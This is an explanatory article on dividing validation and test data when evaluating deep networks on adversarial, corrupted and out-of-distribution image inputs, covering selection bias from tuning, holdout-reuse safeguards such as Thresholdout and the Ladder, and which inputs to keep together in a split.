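# Dividing test data to evaluate deep networks on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

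## What are adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets, and why are they divided?

Adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets contain inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. Adversarial sets contain images deliberately altered to fool the network. Out-of-distribution sets contain blurred or noisy photographs, pictures from a hospital or country missing from the training data, or pictures of objects the network has no label for. Researchers use these sets to measure how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and also to make decisions such as where to set an alarm threshold or which version of the network to keep. Scores are biased if they come from the same inputs used to make those decisions, so researchers use one part of the data for decisions and another for scoring. How they divide the data can change which method scores best.

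### The ordinary split, and where it fails

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a deep network, the answer depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers usually split the labelled data into three portions. They use the training portion to set the weights and the validation portion to make other choices, such as how long to train and which of several designs to use. The test portion provides the reported score and should not influence the weights or any of those choices. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a recipe in which researchers may do anything they like with the training set and then rank the models on the test set.

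The recipe works because all three portions are drawn at random from one distribution, meaning one process that produces images and labels with fixed probabilities. Accuracy on the validation portion therefore estimates accuracy on the test portion. The estimate is slightly optimistic because the network was chosen for its high validation accuracy, but otherwise the two differ only by chance. This chance difference tends to be smaller when the portions are larger. For accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), so 90% accuracy on 1,000 validation images has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095, or about one percentage point.

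If the test inputs come from somewhere else, the formula still gives one percentage point, but for the wrong quantity. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides. On held-out slides from the training hospitals the networks averaged 93.2% accuracy, and on slides from a new hospital 70.3%. More validation slides from the old hospitals would not have revealed the drop. (Part of it may have another cause: as Koh and colleagues point out, a comparison of this sort cannot tell a harmful change of setting from a test set that is simply harder for any network.)

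One fix is to shuffle the unusual inputs and split them in half, using one half to tune the network and the other to test it. Both halves then share a distribution, so the textbook argument holds again, but only for that kind of input. If both halves contain the same artificial fog, the score measures how well a network tuned on fog performs in fog. That is useful when fog is expected, but little help in predicting how the network will perform under a disturbance nobody foresaw.

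### Four kinds of unusual input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a given network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step way to make them, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the network's error J would change with each pixel of the image x (the gradient), then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

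x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The small moves add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel moves by more than ε. In the illustration that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) takes from them, a change too faint to notice turns the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

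Corrupted inputs contain damage that was not designed to fool the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five strengths each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One example is a picture of a frog covered in coloured speckles.

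A new domain is a setting, such as a hospital, a camera or a country, that affects the data in its own way. The slides from the unseen hospital belong in this category because laboratories stain tissue differently, although the task is still to decide whether a slide shows a tumour.

When an input belongs to a class the network wasn't trained on, none of the network's labels is correct. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes from airplane to truck, still assigns one of those ten labels to a picture of an apple or a mountain.

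Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as out-of-distribution. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting foreign inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for unknown classes, so they count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution when "dog" is a known class. Koh and colleagues also apply the term to the unseen hospital. This broader usage suits questions about dividing data, because a new hospital raises the same dilemma as a new class. Under this usage, in-distribution (ID) data comes from the same distribution as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different one. The source of a group of test inputs is the dataset, domain, attack or corruption type that supplies them.

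### Two tasks

The first three kinds of input have a right answer, and one task is to give it despite the change. The other task is to notice that an input is foreign and flag it. Flagging is the only good outcome for the apple, which has no right answer. An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for how foreign each input x looks and flags x when S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

Classifying altered images correctly can conflict with detecting unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags every blurry picture of a dog withholds pictures that the network might have classified correctly. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures as in-distribution, most detectors became clearly worse at telling known classes from unknown ones. Adversarial images are mostly used to test classification, but they can also be used to test detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack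 a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a leading set of attacks, at its usual strength, changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

### How the scores work

The usual score on corrupted inputs is accuracy averaged over corruption types and strengths. An average makes less sense against an attacker, who looks for the worst case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. One common rule for CIFAR-10 permits each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range.

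Nobody can try every alteration of an input, and computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. In practice, robust accuracy means the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried, which is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. A first attack makes it misclassify 300 of them, and a second attack, run on the remaining 600, makes it misclassify 50 more. Robust accuracy is then 55%, and a third attack could lower that figure but not raise it.

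The most common score for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With OOD as the positive class, the curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold is loosened. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four ID inputs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD input scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold and, as *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) notes, it doesn't depend on how many inputs of each class the test contains.

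A detector in use needs a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of the negative class that a detector mistakes for positive when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive class. The result depends on which class counts as positive, and papers differ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, counts ID inputs as positive. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise describes FPR@95 as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID.

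For the seven scores above, FPR@95 depends on which class is positive. If OOD is positive, the detector has to catch all three OOD inputs, since two out of three falls short of 95%. This lowers the threshold to 0.4, and one of the four ID inputs scores above it, so FPR@95 is 25%. If ID is positive, the detector has to accept all four ID inputs. It then also accepts one of the three OOD inputs, the one at 0.4, so FPR@95 is 33%. AUROC is 11/12 either way, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. From here on, OOD is the positive class unless a named paper uses the opposite convention.

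### Decisions that use up data

Five kinds of decision commonly draw on data that could otherwise have gone into the score.

- A detector needs a threshold. ID data alone can supply it: with 1,000 ID validation images, a threshold that accepts 95% of them leaves the 50 most foreign-looking ones outside.
- Most methods have hyperparameters, settings that training does not learn. ODIN has a temperature, which rescales the network's output before it becomes probabilities, and the size of a small nudge to each input. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 nudge sizes, 210 combinations in all, and kept the one with the lowest FPR@95.
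- Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the network, and somebody has to pick one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its error under attack reached 43.2% partway through and had climbed back to 51.4% by the end, so the pick was worth eight points. Ordinary validation error can be a poor guide here. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, error on clean validation images went flat while error on attacked ones did not, and they used the attacked ones to decide when to stop.
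- An attack has settings too, such as the size and number of its steps. A badly tuned attack makes the network look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models with attacks that need no tuning and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, often by more than 10%.
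- Retraining consumes inputs outright. If a team labels 200 images on which a network may be failing and trains on them, those 200 can no longer show whether the network has improved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, leave them out and score the retrained network on the remainder.

### Where validation data can come from

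The option that needs the least data is to use only ID data. That is enough to set a threshold, as above, but a hyperparameter search usually needs substitutes for the outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes them from the training set by leaving out a few classes, training a network on the rest, and treating the missing classes as OOD. It compares this method with two simpler substitutes, images of random noise and ID images with adversarial changes. Tuning uses no real outliers, and it remains unclear how well the substitutes resemble the outliers that appear later.

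Within-source validation uses held-out samples from the same source as the test data. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tuned ODIN on them, and reported results on the rest. No image appears in both sets, but the detector's settings have already been fitted to the kinds of images in the test, such as street scenes or noise. This is a form of oracle selection, which means choosing a model or setting with labelled data from the test distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses the extreme form, with no hold-out. For each type of image artefact, it reports each detector's result with the hyperparameters that did best on that type. This shows the best each method could achieve, which is more than a user without labelled outliers can expect.

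In held-out-source validation, researchers make their modelling choices using some unusual sources and report results on another that they did not use for those choices. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), because tuning on the 15 test types would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead tests on 19 corruption types, apparently the 15 plus the four, which leaves none for validation. In *WILDS*, the wildlife photographs for training, validation and testing come from three separate sets of cameras.

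Some protocols fall between the last two. For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tune detectors on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and test on its other classes as well as on digits, textures and scenes. The digits come from a different source than the tuning data, but the other Tiny ImageNet classes are new classes from the same dataset. Whether their source counts as held out depends on which inputs must stay together in a split.

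### Choosing which inputs to label

All of this assumes that the unusual inputs already have labels, but often they do not, and labelling takes expert time. Test selection means choosing a few inputs from a large unlabelled pool for people to label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish three purposes: to expose as many of the network's faults as possible, to estimate its accuracy on the whole pool, and to find the inputs that will improve it most in retraining. They sort 15 selection methods into six families: those that pick the inputs the network is least certain about, aim for variety, look for inputs that differ from the training data, sample so as to mirror the pool, take representatives from clusters, or combine several of these approaches. In their comparison, the methods select 50 to 200 inputs from pools of roughly 5,600 to 25,000. The experimenters chose to make their shifted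 pools half ID and half OOD, and a method that favours strange-looking inputs will draw mostly from the OOD half.

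## How does making choices on the test data raise a score?

Most of the decisions described so far are made by trying several settings on some data and keeping the one that scores best. A setting can score best because it is good or because it was lucky on those particular inputs. Because of this luck, the best setting's score is, on average, higher than its accuracy on new inputs of the same kind.

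### The best of k settings

Take k settings with the same true accuracy p and score each of them on the same n images. Each measured accuracy is p plus an error, which is roughly normal with standard deviation s = √(p(1−p)/n), the standard error. A researcher who reports a setting at random reports p on average. If the errors are independent, a researcher who reports the best setting reports, on average,

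p + s · m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for 2 settings, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100, so most of the gain comes from the first few dozen tries. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) uses an approximation due to Blom, m(k) ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bias doesn't depend on the normal curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of two or more independent scores from one distribution overestimates their mean whenever the scores vary at all.

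If some settings really are better than others, the bias can only be smaller, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the k errors.

The errors are rarely independent, though. All k settings see the same images, and a hard image tends to defeat many of them at once. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of setting i can then be written as

eᵢ = s(√ρ · z₀ + √(1−ρ) · zᵢ),

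where z₀ is luck that all the settings share, zᵢ is luck peculiar to setting i, and all the z's are independent standard normals. The variance is still s²(ρ + 1 − ρ) = s², and the covariance of any two errors is s²ρ, as required. The shared term moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot affect which setting wins, and it averages to zero. The expected gain is therefore s · √(1−ρ) · m(k). *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) derives the same factor for candidates that need not be equally good.

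With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 50%, s = √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 points. One research group tries its method in 2 settings and reports the highest score, which is 50.9% on average. Another group tries an equally good method in 50 settings, and its highest score is 53.6% on average. The second method appears 2.7 points better. If ρ is 0.75, the factor √0.25 halves both gains and the gap shrinks to 1.3 points.

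We can estimate a realistic ρ from published data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Treating the models as equally accurate, this gives ρ ≈ 1 − 0.15/0.38 ≈ 0.6, which cuts the gain by a bit more than a third. Fifty settings of one detector are probably more alike than these classifiers.

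All of this assumes the researcher fixed the k settings in advance. Someone who looks at each result before designing the next attempt can inflate the score much more. Mania and colleagues give a possible error on the order of √(log k / n) for settings fixed in advance, and up to √(k/n) for settings chosen using earlier results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that choosing attributes using the holdout (labelled data kept out of training) can raise the score even when there is nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, gave each one 10,000 random attributes, and chose the labels by coin flip. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on each, then added up 500 of them to make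 a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. By chance alone, each chosen attribute favours the correct label by about 0.0153 on average on the holdout. The sum of 500 favours it by about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4. That average is a third of a standard deviation above zero, so the classifier gets about 63% of the examples right.

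### Sampling noise and information about the source

The gain from this kind of luck shrinks as the amount of data grows. Using four times as many images halves s, which halves the gain. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes selection bias as mainly a small-sample phenomenon. According to the paper, the bias builds up while the candidates are close together, and more data adds almost nothing to it once one candidate has pulled ahead.

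But tuning also picks up information about the source of the test inputs, and that does not fade. Suppose a detector has one hyperparameter with two possible values, and a rival detector has nothing to tune. All three options wrongly flag the same share of ID images. They catch these shares of the outliers from two sources:

| | Source A (digits) | Source B (textures) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, value 1 | 90% | 60% |
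| Detector, value 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Rival | 75% | 75% |

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 pictures of digits, tunes a detector on 1,000 of them and reports its score on the other 1,000. The researcher will almost certainly choose value 1, because the difference of 20 points is more than eleven times its standard error. The reported score, about 90%, is an unbiased estimate of the detector's performance on digits. The detector appears to beat its rival by 15 points, but it loses by 15 on textures. With two million pictures of digits, the choice and both results would be the same.

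Splitting source A in half removed the effect of luck with particular pictures from the reported score, but the effect of fitting the source remained, as with the fog earlier. Only a test on another source, such as B, would reveal the 60%.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the first effect on 13 fairly small benchmark datasets. Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, is older and simpler than a deep network and had only two hyperparameters. In the biased protocol, they tuned it once on all the data, then split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn with the hyperparameters fixed. In the fair protocol, they retuned it for each test without using the test part. The biased protocol gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The error was 26.3%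 instead of 27.5% on the breast cancer data and 3.7% instead of 4.3% on the thyroid data, and differences of this size often separate competing algorithms.

It would be convenient if a biased protocol at least treated every method alike, but it doesn't. Cawley and Talbot also examined a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five of 100 random splits and uses the median hyperparameters for all of them. On the heart disease data this lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 point and that of a Gaussian process classifier by only 0.3. The shortcut favours methods whose tuning is least reliable. (Reuse of test data explains only part of this. Taking a median also steadies the hyperparameters, and the shortcut flattered the classifier even when every training and test set was separate.)

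Tuning on a noisy score can also lead to a worse choice. When Cawley and Talbot gave the classifier a separate hyperparameter for every input feature, its tuning score on the heart data improved, but its test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tuned 11 open-weight language models on mathematics and law questions and found that the winning configuration's score was consistently too high. Putting a confidence interval around that score did not reduce the bias.

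In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether repeated use of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had inflated scores. They collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They divided the gap between a model's error on the old and new images into three parts: adaptation to the old test images, a change in the distribution, and the random error of the new sample. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

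Recht and colleagues attribute those drops mostly to a change in distribution rather than to a decade of test-set reuse. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They also built three versions of the new ImageNet set that differed in how readily human annotators had matched the images to their classes. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 above it. They concede that reuse could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which comparing models would not reveal.

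Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the change in distribution by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used to show participants their scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points, and public scores did not tend to be higher. Even competitions with up to 35,000 submissions showed no large effect.

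Five competitions were exceptions, and they may be the most relevant cases for small adversarial or OOD sets. One had a split that was not properly random. One had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting from reuse.

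Many adversarial and OOD sets are much smaller than that. The 66 ImageNet models average 75.6% accuracy. At that accuracy, the standard error is 0.19 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1.36 on 1,000 images, so the same search over settings can produce about seven times as much bias on the smaller set. The number of images can also overstate the number of independent tests, as with the seven people, because ten attacked versions of one photograph are not independent. The similarity between models should still limit the bias, and reusing a set of 10,000 attacked images may add little. But neither study was designed to measure reuse of attacked images or outliers, and their results are weak evidence that a set of a few hundred can be reused safely.

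### Ways to limit access to the test data

The simplest remedy is to keep a portion of the test data, such as Kaggle's private set, out of all tuning decisions. This works only once, because if a researcher sees a disappointing result on that portion and goes back to tuning, it becomes validation data.

Nested validation makes better use of scarce data, and it is the fair protocol in Cawley and Talbot's experiment. The researcher divides the data into, for example, ten parts, sets one aside, chooses the settings using further splits of the other nine, and computes a score on the part set aside. The researcher repeats this for each part and averages the ten scores. Because each round may choose different settings, the average describes the whole procedure, including tuning. This requires ten searches instead of one, which takes little compute for a detector that only rescores stored outputs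 but a lot if every setting requires training a network again. If the ten parts are ten sources, this is held-out-source validation.

Another approach is to let researchers return to the same data but tell them less each time. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, which they call Thresholdout, puts a program between the researcher and the holdout:

1. The researcher submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
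2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, plus a little random noise, the program returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With T at 4 points, if a model scores 63% on the training data and 61% on the holdout, Thresholdout usually returns 63%. If a model scores 70% and 60%, Thresholdout returns roughly 60% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single example, a property computer scientists call differential privacy. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that use up budget grows more slowly than n². On the coin-flip data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%,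 though with a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

Thresholdout is hard to apply to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. If the training set holds clean images and the holdout set holds attacked ones, the two accuracies will differ by more than the threshold on nearly every query, which will soon use up the budget. To avoid this, the training set would need attacked images too.

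Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step η, only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a step of 1 point and a best of 80%, a submission at 80.6% shows as 80% and one at 81.4% shows as 81%. This hides small fluctuations, and the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, so the full history of feedback contains little information about the hidden labels. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error of the best score grows like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while the error on a leaderboard that shows every score almost exactly can be on the order of √(k/n).

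A second version replaces the chosen η with the standard error of the image-by-image difference between the new submission and the best one. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the rule does no harm. One weakness is that a participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

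Kaggle uses a cruder limit on how often people may submit, and some work on new domains caps the number of queries to the test domain. The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the holdout. A detector tuned on digits through either method would still miss 40% of the textures.

### Why not use default settings, or the best on the test?

A researcher could also avoid needing a validation portion by leaving every method at its default settings or by giving each method the settings that work best on the test data. Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues (2021) argue against both in *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*. They study anomaly detection in tabular data, which is close to OOD detection and has the same shortage of labelled outliers.

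Comparing methods at their default settings assumes that users won't tune them, so it penalises methods that depend heavily on their settings. Defaults also differ between papers and software packages. An old default may do well because it was chosen using the same datasets as the new comparison, and a new method has no default, so its inventors must choose one some other way. Comparing methods at the settings that score best on the test data is too optimistic, because it assumes that users can always guess the best settings.

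Soenen and colleagues ran six detectors on 16 datasets with each kind of setting, and also with settings tuned on a small labelled validation set. The average AUROC came out as follows:

| Detector | Default | Best on test | Tuned on validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| k nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
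| Histogram-based | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cluster-based | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The support vector machine ties for first place when its settings are chosen for the best test score, but comes last when they are tuned on a validation set, scoring even lower than with its default settings. Its validation and test scores differed by 0.164 on average, against 0.033 for the histogram method, so a good validation score was a poor guide to its test score. This is a strong case against choosing settings on the test data. However, the proposed alternative still validates within a single source, because the validation anomalies come from the same dataset as the test anomalies.

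### How large should each portion be?

Once a separate test portion exists, the optimism of the validation score stops mattering, because nobody reports it. A small validation portion does its harm through bad choices, and a small test portion through a noisy result. For 1,000 inputs, accuracies near 50% and settings whose errors have correlation 0.75, the standard errors in percentage points are:

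| Validation inputs | Test inputs | Difference between two settings (validation) | Reported accuracy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 750 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 750 | 250 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Moving from 100 validation inputs to 250 makes the choice much more reliable and leaves the final score almost as precise. Beyond 500, the gain in reliability no longer justifies the loss of precision. If two candidates differ by ten points, 100 inputs will usually identify the better one. None of these splits will do so reliably if the difference is half a point, but the wrong choice then lowers the score by only that much. When Cawley and Talbot repeated a search with 100 random validation sets, the chosen hyperparameters clustered much more tightly around the true optimum with 256 examples in each set than with 64.

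For detectors, the number of outliers matters more than the total number of inputs. Soenen and colleagues use the fact that a detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with variance (V+1)/(12γ(1−γ)V²), where V is the number of validation inputs and γ is the share of them that are outliers. For V = 100 and γ = 5%, the standard deviation is 0.13, and one guessing detector in twenty will score above 0.72. If 50 of the 100 inputs are outliers, one in twenty will score above 0.60.

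They advise using about 100 validation inputs, or enough to tell a typical detector from guessing at the 5% level. With about 100, most of their detectors beat the defaults, but the cluster-based method and the support vector machine needed about 250 to match the best single setting for all the datasets. Separating two settings with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 takes far more outliers than telling a detector from guessing.

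## Which inputs must stay on the same side of a split?

A set of corrupted images usually contains many versions of the same photograph, and a set of outliers contains many pictures of the same class. Before dividing such a set, researchers have to decide which inputs to keep together, in groups that can range from single inputs to whole datasets.

| Inputs that stay together | What the test score then measures | What the two portions can still share |
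|---|---|---|
| None: single inputs, shuffled | Performance on more images of the same kind | Photographs, classes, corruption types, datasets |
| All versions of a photograph | Performance on new photographs with familiar damage | Classes, corruption types, datasets |
| All images of a class | Detection of new unknown classes | The general look of the dataset |
| All images with one corruption type | Performance under a new kind of damage | Photographs, and damage that looks alike |
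| A whole dataset | Detection of outliers from a new collection | Photographs that one dataset took from another |

For a new hospital or country the natural unit is the domain, and for adversarial images it may be the attack.

### Photographs and their copies

CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Some papers use only the 15 test types. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts* (2023) counts 19, including the four meant for validation. With 19 types at five strengths, each photograph appears in 95 versions, and the set contains 950,000 images.

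Suppose a researcher shuffles all 950,000 images, which are 95 versions of each of 10,000 photographs, and puts 10% in the validation portion. A photograph is absent from that portion only if all 95 of its versions land in the test portion, which has probability 0.9⁹⁵ ≈ 0.000045. On average, that happens to fewer than one of the 10,000 photographs. Even a validation portion of 1% would contain at least one version of about 62% of the photographs.

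How much harm this does depends on what the validation portion is used for. Setting a single threshold uses almost no information about any one photograph, but retraining the network on the validation portion shows it the right answer for nearly every photograph in the test. The network can then recognise a frog in a blurred photograph because it was trained on a foggy version of the same photograph.

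Counting the copies as independent images also makes the result look too precise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.04 percentage points for 950,000 independent images and 0.4 for 10,000. The correct value lies between these. If r is the correlation between the network's results on two versions of a photograph, the full set is equivalent to about 950,000/(1 + 94r) independent images, or about 19,800 if r = 0.5.

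To split by photograph, the researcher numbers the photographs, draws 200 from each of the ten classes, and puts all 95 versions of each drawn photograph in the validation portion. The validation portion then has 190,000 images and the test portion has the other 760,000. The two portions share every corruption type but no photographs.

Sharing distortion types between training and test data can raise accuracy substantially, even when the two sets have no photograph in common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) retrained a large network on ImageNet training photographs with six artificial distortions, then tested it on ImageNet validation photographs with the same six. Average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7%. They did this only to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, but if a comparison of methods split the data only by photograph, a gain like this could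 be mistaken for general robustness.

### Classes

For OOD detectors, keeping each class on one side of the split matters more than keeping each photograph on one side. Some methods train on sample outliers, a technique called outlier exposure. If those samples include apples, apples are no longer an unknown class, so performance on other pictures of apples is weak evidence of how well the detector will handle a class it hasn't seen.

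Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, built a form of cross-validation around this problem. As in nested validation, each of k parts of the data, called folds, serves once as the test. DCV-ROOD divides ID and OOD data differently:

1. It spreads the images of each ID class evenly over the k folds, so that every fold has the same mix of known classes. These are stratified folds.
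2. It deals out the OOD classes whole, so that all pictures of one class go into the same fold. These are grouped folds.
3. It joins each ID fold to one OOD fold.
4. It trains on k − 1 of the joined folds, leaving out the outliers if the method does not use them, and tests on the remaining one. After k rounds it averages the scores.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as OOD data and five folds, each fold contains a fifth of the images from each CIFAR-10 class and all the images from 20 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The CIFAR-10 classes have to be on both sides of the split because the detector must learn to recognize them.

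When a dataset's classes form a hierarchy, the split must account for more than one level of it. Suppose a network distinguishes canines from felines, and the photographs also have breed labels. If every Shih Tzu is in the test fold, the detector may flag Shih Tzus as OOD even though "canine" is a known class. If all the outliers are birds, the task is too easy. The version for hierarchies therefore first chooses a fixed share of the classes within each superclass, such as mammals, to be OOD. It then distributes the ID images across the folds by their finest label, so that every fold has every breed. Finally, it divides the OOD classes of each superclass among the folds separately and merges the results fold by fold, so that every test fold has outliers that resemble the known classes.

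This last step works fully only if each superclass has at least as many OOD classes as there are folds. Each CIFAR-100 superclass has five classes, so with five folds all of them would have to be OOD, leaving no known classes.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked DCV-ROOD against reference results, which they treated as the truth. To get these, they ran eight detectors on 100 random divisions of the data and averaged the results, for 11 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with and without outlier exposure. Their main score was the share of outliers caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. In the reference results, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly on this score at the 5% level. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times and counted how often each of those 19 differences was significant again. Sixteen were significant in all ten runs and three in nine, an average of 187/19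 = 9.84 out of 10. At the 10% level, 21 pairs differed in the reference results and the average was 207/21 = 9.86, the highest agreement they report. For the other scores, such as AUROC and accuracy, the average ranged from 8.0 to 9.3.

DCV-ROOD also gave false alarms. For the nine pairs that did not differ significantly in the reference at the 5% level, it found a difference in two runs out of ten on average. Most of these false alarms came from two pairs that only just missed significance in the reference (p = 0.059 and 0.074), so they are not very worrying.

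The agreement is high for a method that needs far fewer runs than the reference, but it is weaker evidence for grouping by class, because the reference divisions also kept the test classes out of training. The agreement score does not show which of the two detectors performs better.

The same experiments suggest that outliers split by class can still share features that distinguish them from ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten letters as outliers, the eight detectors caught 25% of the letters on average. After the network had trained on other letters, they caught 99%. When the known and unknown classes both came from CIFAR-100, training on outliers raised the average only from 28% to 30%. The network probably learned to spot handwriting, which is enough to flag a letter it has never seen. That shortcut doesn't exist when the known and unknown classes come from the same collection.

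### Corruption types

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types for testing and four for validation. The validation types come from the same four families as the test types: speckle noise from noise, Gaussian blur from blur, spatter from weather and altered saturation from digital damage. Researchers may train on distortions other than the test corruptions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions themselves and ask anyone who does to say so clearly.

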